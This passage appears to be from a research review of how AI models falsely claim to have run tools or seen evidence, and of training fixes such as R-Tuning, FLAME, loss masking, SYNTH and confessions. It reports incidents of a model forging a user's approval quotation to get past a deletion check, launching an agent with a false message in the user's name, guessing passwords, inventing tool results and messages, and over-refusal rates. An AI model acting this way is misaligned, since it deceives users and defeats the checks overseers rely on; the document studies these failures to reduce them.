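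Gurram's study also shows that simple grading can mark invented answers correct. In its ordinary runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash ran no tool 94% of the time, yet a simple text comparison with the benchmark's stored answers marked it correct on 63.4% of tasks. This happened because the stored answers only described the task, and the model's inventions mentioned the right city or event. When Gurram checked the tool calls and the values the tools would have returned, the score was 5.6%.

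People made the same mistake. Three annotators labelled a sample of runs from the stored task descriptions, and their majority verdict differed from Gurram's check in 18 cases. In eight of these, the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool. A developer who used such labels as a reward would train the model to invent results. These models may have had better graders, so the experiment shows how reward could cause the problem but not whether it did.

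### Tools that return nothing usable

A tool can also run but return nothing useful. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,024 requests for exact values held in fictional systems, such as a bank balance or flight status. Their software forced the model to call the right tool, which returned the same unusable reply each time the model retried.

A response counted as dishonest if it gave a value without a warning or gave a false reason for declining, such as a nonexistent privacy policy. Saying that the tool had failed counted as honest. The main results cover 688 requests for information that the tool was supposed to provide. They leave out the other 336 requests, where a model could truthfully reply that the tool did not offer what the user wanted.

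Gemini 2.5 Flash was dishonest in 14.10% of the 688 cases when its instructions told it to base its answer on the tool's value, and in 10.17% without that instruction. The table breaks this down by type of failure, with 86 cases of each. The last two replies in the table reported an error, and the others had the status "ok".

| Tool's reply | Dishonest, no instruction about tool output | Dishonest, told to use the tool's value |
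|---|---|---|
| Value redacted | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| Value corrupted | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| Value out of date or unavailable | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| Needed field missing | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| Empty result | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| Reply cut off before the value | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| Server error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Timeout | 1.2% | 0.0% |

When told to use the tool's value, the model reported every failure that the tool labelled as an error. The problem arose almost entirely when the tool labelled a failure "ok" and the model had to detect it unaided.

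The 45.3% for redacted values may overstate how often the model made up a value, because Sethi and colleagues also count it as fabrication when a model passes on an unusable value without comment. Their example is "The current balance is #Zx!!", which is useless, but the user can see that something has gone wrong. An invented balance of $4,182.30 is much worse, and the published rates combine the two.

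The surrounding software is the best explanation here, since the same model's rate went from 0% to 45.3% depending on what the tool returned. The prompt matters too. Sethi and colleagues examined the standard prompts of nine frameworks for building agents, and none included instructions for when a tool fails. With the CrewAI prompt, which has the firmest requirement for a final answer, the rate was 24.67%, although the researchers measured it slightly differently.

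They then told the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering, and listed what counts as failure. Dishonest responses fell from 14.10% to 0.87%, with 92 responses improving and one getting worse. Telling the model to check the tool's reply, without giving it an alternative to answering, reduced the rate only to 6.54%. So the model could nearly always detect an unusable reply, but it often answered anyway unless the prompt gave it a way to report failure.

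Moon's small models also abstained far more often once the prompt offered "I abstain" as a reply, but they largely ignored the confidence threshold. The tool test could miss a similar weakness because every tool call in it failed, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would get a perfect score. Developers would need to test the instruction on successful calls before relying on it.

Only one of 5,111 responses gave a value with a warning that it might be unreliable. Three other models, one from Google and two open models from OpenAI, also fabricated more when told to use the tool's value. A larger Gemini model labeled the responses, and one person checked its labels on a sample of 30, so small differences between the rates mean little.

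### False reports in everyday use

Most real requests come with what the model needs, so tests with missing pictures and broken tools produce much higher rates of false claims than users would see. When it released GPT-5, OpenAI also published an estimate, based on ChatGPT conversations, that 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from GPT-5 with reasoning were deceptive. An automatic monitor counted a response as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions, such as by falsely claiming to have completed an action, whether or not the model intended to deceive.

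Anthropic monitors internal use of its models and describes several incidents in which Fable 5.1 made false claims about people. In one, the model set out to delete a computing job to free capacity for an experiment, but a safety check required the user's explicit approval. The model supplied a quotation that the user had never written, beginning "Bypass limit for deletes please".

In another incident, a user told Fable 5.1 to post a code review. A second agent refused to post it without direct instructions from the user, so Fable 5.1 started a new agent and gave it a message in the user's name with the false statement "I wrote the body and the six inline comments myself". An automatic safeguard blocked the command. Anthropic found models working around restrictions in these ways in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

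Imitation can explain the wording of these messages, but reward for completing tasks better explains why the model wrote them. Both messages removed an obstacle to finishing a job, and Anthropic also concludes that the model was trying to complete the user's task. The deletion check contributed by accepting the model's own text as proof of what the user had written. This resembles the error in Ortega and colleagues' example, where a model mistakes its own choice for evidence of where the prize is, except that here the error was in the software.

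A third incident is harder to explain by reward because the model invented a message that did nothing to help with its task. Someone had asked Fable 5.1 to count consecutive alerts that no human had answered. It reported that a user, whose name it had made up, had written "well done Claude!", and it reset the count to zero. A model imitating workplace conversations might produce such a message because someone eventually replies in most of them.

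Anthropic has some direct evidence that reward can teach a model to act without information it needs. A small fraction of its training tasks began at a login screen, but the prompt did not supply a working password, and models could earn reward by guessing common ones such as "admin123". Anthropic reports that the habit spread to other computer tasks. In a separate test that did not have this flaw, all the models it tried guessed passwords in every run, so the test can't be used to measure how much of the habit came from the faulty tasks. The incentive to guess a password is the same as the incentive to guess a log time, although a guessed password isn't a false claim. Anthropic removed these tasks from later training.

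Reading a model's private reasoning can help catch false reports, but this may be getting harder. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, is less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The software's record of tool calls is a more reliable way to verify a model's claims that it ran or checked something.

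## Changing the training data to reduce false claims

A record of tool calls lets developers catch a false claim after a model has made it. They can also change the training data so that the model makes fewer false claims. The right change depends on what was missing. If the model doesn't know some facts, developers have to find out what it does know before they write the training answers. If the writer had evidence that the example leaves out, developers can add that evidence or stop training the model on the words that depend on it. If the writer invented the evidence, developers need to use text with a real source instead, or label the invention.

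### Teaching a model to say that it is unsure

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) had a model answer each question in a training set and compared its answer with the correct one. Every training example kept the correct answer, then added the question "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" and the reply "I am sure" if the model had been right or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. After fine-tuning, the model answers a new question and then rates its answer with one of these two replies.

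They scored the models by average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. On exam subjects that were not in the training data, LLaMA 13B scored 77.4 after R-Tuning and 67.4 after ordinary fine-tuning. On unfamiliar kinds of factual question, however, the 7B model scored lower with R-Tuning (74.6) than without it (78.1).

On three sets of questions with false premises or made-up concepts, the 13B model declined to answer 96–98% of the time. After ordinary fine-tuning, it declined only 2–12% of the time, even though the prompt allowed it to refuse. But all of these questions should be refused, so the test doesn't measure how often the model refuses questions it could answer. The accuracy figures have a similar weakness, because they count only the questions a model answered.

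The labels themselves could cause over-refusal. Gekhman and colleagues found many facts that a model recalls on some attempts and not others. If the model's one answer happens to be wrong, R-Tuning teaches it to be unsure of a fact that it can often produce. A variant of the method samples ten answers and measures how much they disagree:

*u* = −(sum over different answers of *p* × ln *p*)

Here *p* is the share of the ten samples that gave a particular answer. The value of *u* is 0 when all ten answers are identical and about 2.3 when all ten differ. Zhang and colleagues labelled the half of the questions with the highest *u* "unsure", however many of them the model knew. They labelled the rest "sure", including any where the model gave the same wrong answer ten times.

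*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its open models, describes a check that is less likely to discard facts the model half remembers:

1. Llama 3 writes a factual question about a snippet of text.
2. It answers the question several times.
3. Acting as a judge, it compares the answers with the snippet and rates how informative they are.
4. If the answers are consistently informative and wrong, it writes a refusal, which becomes the training answer.

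The method therefore targets questions that the model answers confidently and wrongly, and leaves alone those it sometimes gets right.

*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applies R-Tuning to models that look up passages before they answer. It also tests training on examples that include passages in the prompt. The target is a refusal if the model and the passages together can't supply the answer. This setup is closer to how people use chatbots now, since a model with a search tool may have good evidence for a fact it never learned.

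### Building answers from the model's own knowledge

Instead of adding refusals, a developer can keep facts the model doesn't know out of the training answers. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) shows that training on more accurate answers can make a model less accurate. The researchers had Llama 2 7B write biographies, either from memory or with retrieved passages in its prompt. With the passages, 55.4% of its claims were correct, compared with 39.1% from memory. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set of biographies. The copy trained on the more accurate set did slightly worse, with 35.7% of its claims correct, compared with 37.9% for the other copy.

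Preference training made the gap much larger. When Lin and colleagues trained the model to prefer biographies written with passages over its own, 23.5% of its claims were correct. The passages were unshared evidence, like Carla's log. When they instead trained it to prefer its more accurate biographies over its less accurate ones, 41.6% were correct.

In their main experiment, they used Llama 2 70B and 3,200 general instructions with answers written by people. A model separated the instructions that called for facts from those that didn't, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. For the factual instructions, they replaced the human answers with answers from the pretrained model, which had five human examples in its prompt to show the style. In a second stage, they used preference pairs chosen for accuracy as well as the standard pairs chosen for helpfulness. The table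 shows the results for biographies.

| Training | Claims correct | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, five examples in prompt | 53.1% | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| Human answers | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| FLAME, first stage | 49.5% | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| Human answers, then standard preferences | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| FLAME, both stages | 47.9% | 25.9 | 28.5 |

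After the first stage, the model gave about one fewer correct claim per biography and seven fewer wrong ones. After both stages, it gave more correct claims and fewer wrong ones than the standard model, and an AI judge rated the two models' answers to general instructions about equally. For a little-known actor, the standard model wrote a detailed biography with many errors, and the FLAME model wrote a shorter one. More than half of its claims were still wrong. Becker and colleagues' 2026 method of filtering training answers has the same aim.

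### References to a guide that is no longer there

Hidden evidence can also be a set of instructions. Agents often work with a "skill", a guide that the software adds to the prompt, and developers want the model to learn the guide's methods so that it no longer needs the text. They usually have the model complete tasks with the guide in its prompt, then fine-tune it on its own successful transcripts with the guide removed. But some of these transcripts still refer to the guide, in sentences such as "According to the task guidance, I need to create it."

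In *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) measured how often the trained models cite the guide. They tested the models on simulated household chores, online shopping, and ARC puzzles, which require finding the rule that transforms a grid. No model had the guide during the test. The table gives percentages of test runs for Qwen3.5-4B.

| Training | Cites a missing source: chores | Shopping | Puzzles | Succeeds: chores | Shopping | Puzzles |
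|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 39.4 | 6.8 | 2.0 |
| Guide kept in prompts | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 76.3 | 35.4 | 5.3 |
| Guide removed | 16.1 | 46.0 | 15.8 | 83.9 | 39.2 | 13.3 |
| Guide removed, citing sentences masked | 4.4 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 85.0 | 41.6 | 16.8 |

The middle two rows use the same transcripts and differ only in whether the training prompt contains the guide, so comparing them is a clean test of the averaging argument. The results fit the argument. The model trained with the guide in its prompt learned to cite the guide when it was there, while the model trained without it learned to cite a guide it couldn't see. The drawback of keeping the guide is that the model learns less that it can use without it.

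Masking avoids most of this drawback. Liu and colleagues left the citing sentences in the transcripts but did not train the model to write them. Across both model sizes and all three tasks, this cut references to a missing source by 72.5–94.6% without a significant loss of task success. The masked sentences were at most 1.21% of the tokens in the 4B model's data. Masking a similar number of randomly chosen sentences left the rate of these references on the shopping task at 49.4%, so the improvement did not come from training on less text.

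Finding the right sentences is the hard part. For each token, Liu and colleagues compared the original model's probabilities with and without the guide:

Δ = log *q*(token | guide, earlier text) − log *q*(token | earlier text)

A large Δ shows that a word depends on the guide, but a sensible plan can depend on it too. "I should check the container" is still a reasonable sentence without the guide, whereas "According to the skill, I should check the container" is not. They therefore also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal representation of each sentence, using labels from a larger model. Searching for telltale words worked much worse, especially on the shopping task, where words like "instruction" have many legitimate uses. Keyword search was easier in the X-ray reports that Quigley and colleagues searched.

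Two simpler remedies failed. Telling the model not to mention the guide while it wrote the chore transcripts raised the share containing a reference to a missing source from 38.9% to 51.9%, partly because the model began to mention the instruction itself. Reinforcement learning for task success improved success but left the rate of false references at 69–86% of its earlier level. A model that cites a missing guide can still put the right object in the right place, so rewarding task success does not discourage false references.

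### Leaving tool results out of the training penalty

An agent's transcript mixes the model's words with text from its tools. Suppose the model writes a command to open Tuesday's log, the software inserts "finished 14:02", and the model reports that time. Imitating the whole transcript would teach the model to write the log line too. To prevent this, developers mask it:

1. The software records whether the model or a tool wrote each token.
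2. It gives each token a number *m*, which is 1 for the model's tokens and 0 for the tool's.
3. The model reads the transcript in order, including the log line, and assigns each token a probability *p*.
4. Training multiplies each token's penalty by *m* and averages over the model's own tokens:

penalty = −(sum of *m* × log *p*) / (sum of *m*)

The log line adds nothing to the penalty, but the model still reads it before it answers, so it can learn to take the time from the log. Reinforcement learning needs the same mask. Without it, a good final answer would also make the tool's text more likely, although the model did not choose that text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that developers easily get the mask wrong. It recommends automatic checks that the mask has one number per token and that the numbers are not all 0.

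*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared training with and without the mask, using reinforcement learning to teach Qwen2.5 models to search Wikipedia. Across seven sets of questions, the 7B model answered an average of 43.1% correctly with masking and 34.3% without, and the 3B model answered 30.3% and 26.2%. *ZeroSearch* (2025) reports a smaller gain for a 3B Llama model, from 34.5% to 36.1%.

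These comparisons measure how often the model answers correctly, not how often it invents search results. Jin and colleagues' software would have prevented most invented results anyway, because it stops the model as soon as it finishes a search command and then inserts the real results. Masking might matter more in software like Gurram's, which let the model keep writing after a tool call. Masking also doesn't prevent a false "I checked", because the model wrote those words itself and they still count toward the penalty.

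### Writing synthetic text from a source

LLaVA's data contained invented details because its author wrote more than the captions could support. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a dataset designed to avoid this in text. SYNTH contains almost 80 billion tokens, all written by models and mostly based on 58,698 Wikipedia articles. One model writes a question about a passage. Another receives the question, the passage and a closely related passage, and writes reasoning and an answer. The developers trained new models, called Baguettotron, on SYNTH alone.

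In 20% of the question-and-answer examples, the right response is a refusal, a correction or a hedge. Without these examples, every question in the data would have a confident answer, and a model would learn to always give one. The reasoning also includes symbols that mark claims as certain or uncertain.

In SYNTH, the model that writes the training examples is given a source passage. The examples meant to teach facts leave that passage out, so the model being trained lacks the evidence behind them. SYNTH compensates by generating about a hundred examples from each passage, which gives that model a good chance of learning the fact itself. Other examples include up to ten passages in the prompt and teach the model to cite them.

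To test accuracy, the developers asked models what they knew about 500 subjects from SYNTH's source articles and checked each claim against the article. Many claims were neither supported nor contradicted, so the table gives two scores.

| Model | Training tokens | Correct, of claims the article could settle | Correct, of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 36 trillion | 65.7% | 31.6% |
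| Baguettotron-600M | 158 billion | 79.3% | 41.7% |
| OLMoE | 5.1 trillion | 82.6% | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 2 trillion | 82.9% | 38.3% |
| Baguettotron-MoE | 50 billion | 81.7% | 46.3% |

The largest SYNTH model was about as precise as its rivals on claims that the article either supported or contradicted, and it made more supported claims. It was trained on a small fraction of the amount of text they used, but the test favoured it because the questions were about articles it had learned from.

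The developers also asked about 600 subjects that were not in the source articles. Baguettotron-MoE declined to answer 67% of the time, compared with 7% for OLMoE. When it answered, its precision fell from 82% to 62%. OLMoE's precision was 81%, probably because its training data included web pages about many of these subjects. Baguettotron-MoE also declined 20% of the time on subjects from its own source articles, which may be partly over-refusal. The main experiments do not show how much of this caution comes from the refusals and hedges in the data, because they replaced the whole dataset or removed only the reasoning.

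The uncertainty symbols give some indication of accuracy. In Baguettotron-MoE, the average accuracy score was 0.50 when the model's reasoning contained mostly symbols of certainty and 0.41 when it contained mostly symbols of doubt. In the smallest model, with 56 million parameters, the score was 0.17 either way. These results are encouraging but modest, perhaps because the symbols in the training data came from a model that could see the passage, and so reflect that model's grounds for confidence rather than the trained model's.

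### Labelling text that should not be believed

Developers can't always replace invented text, but they can label it. If Ben's post were labeled as a guess, a model could learn to write such posts only when given that label.

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) studied how well a label confines what a model learns. For safety tests, they wanted a model that would treat any false fact inside a special tag as true. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on articles, textbook passages and other documents written as if false facts were true, each preceded by a tag that stated the fact. They masked the tag, so the model trained only on the document's text.

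The label worked only at the lowest of three learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment to the model. At that rate, the model accepted the false facts when the label was present, but without it accepted them no more often than the untrained model did. At two and four times that rate, the model began to accept them without the label as well. The higher rates brought no benefit, because with the label all three reached the same level of belief within 64 training steps. A developer who relies on labels therefore needs to test the model without them.

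What the model learned inside the tag also spread to new facts. After training on 10,000 facts, it treated false facts it had never trained on as true in 86% of responses to simple questions about them, up from 9% before training. It sometimes invented authorities to support them and dismissed the truth as outdated. A tag may keep the model from inventing things in ordinary answers, but the model still learns to invent, and anyone can trigger this by putting the tag in a prompt.

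The experiment also shows that training can stop a model from saying honestly where a claim came from. When the original model went along with a tagged fact, it almost always named the prompt as its source. It did this less often after training on the documents, and less often still after reinforcement learning that rewarded it for not mentioning the tag. The SVIT team removed the same kind of disclosure when they rewrote answers that mentioned captions.

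Each tag contained the fact that the document assumed. Sutradhar and Roger did not test labels such as "the writer did not see the picture", which would give the model information only about the writer's access to evidence.

### Rewarding a model for admitting what it did not do

The remedies so far mostly change text that a model imitates. Developers can also add tasks where the only honest way to succeed is to admit that the task can't be finished. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes three kinds: coding tasks with an obstacle such as no network access, questions that needed a tool the developers had disabled, and requests missing an important part, such as an image. OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 for saying that it could not complete them.

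In tests of the same three kinds, GPT-5 made far fewer false reports than o3. The rate fell from 47% to 17% for coding and from 61% to 11% for broken browsing tools, and it also fell sharply for missing charts. On AbstentionBench, a broader test of questions that a model should decline, the share correctly declined rose only from 44% to 53%. The training may therefore have taught GPT-5 to notice particular obstacles more than to abstain in general. But GPT-5 and o3 differ in many ways, so measuring how much these tasks contributed would require a copy of GPT-5 trained without them.

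OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to get a model to admit a false claim after making it. After answering, the model is prompted for a report that lists the instructions it should have followed, whether it followed each one, and anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the report for honesty. That score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for confessing.

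In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes in its private reasoning that exact counts are hard and that it should approximate. It then puts "(12)" after its first sentence, which has 11 words. In its confession, it writes that it broke the rule. The "(12)" is similar to "I checked the log" because it implies a count that the model apparently never made.

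Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, a version of GPT-5 trained this way broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all cases, including those where it followed its instructions. A model that broke its instructions in 22% of cases and hid one violation in five would have the same rate. OpenAI also trained a model with a weak judge that it could fool. As the model learned to exploit the judge, its answers got worse but its confessions became more accurate.

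Confessions leave the false claim in the answer. OpenAI describes its work on them as a small proof of concept. Most of the violations that confessions missed came from genuine confusion, such as the model not recognising that it had made a mistake. A confession might also miss a false "I checked" if the model treats those words as evidence that it did check.

### Which remedies researchers have tested on feigned access

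Only a few of these experiments measure how often a model falsely claims to have run or seen something. Liu and colleagues did so with matched training data, as did the radiology studies that deleted comparisons with earlier scans or restored those scans. OpenAI measured it in GPT-5 without a matched model. OpenAI's 4.4% figure for confessions covers several kinds of misbehaviour, so it does not show how often a confession would expose this kind of false claim.

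The tests of R-Tuning, FLAME, SYNTH and masked tool results measured correct answers, refusals or both, and Sutradhar and Roger measured belief in false facts. None of them measured whether a model is honest about how it got an answer. The same limit applies to Kang and colleagues' relabelling, the 2026 methods for protecting stored facts, and open rubrics. Better recall and more refusals should leave a model with fewer gaps to fill, but it can still misstate where an answer came from. For example, R-Tuning asks the model whether its answer was accurate according to its internal knowledge. A model that knows the job always finishes at about 14:02 could truthfully reply "I am sure" and still claim to have read the time in the log.
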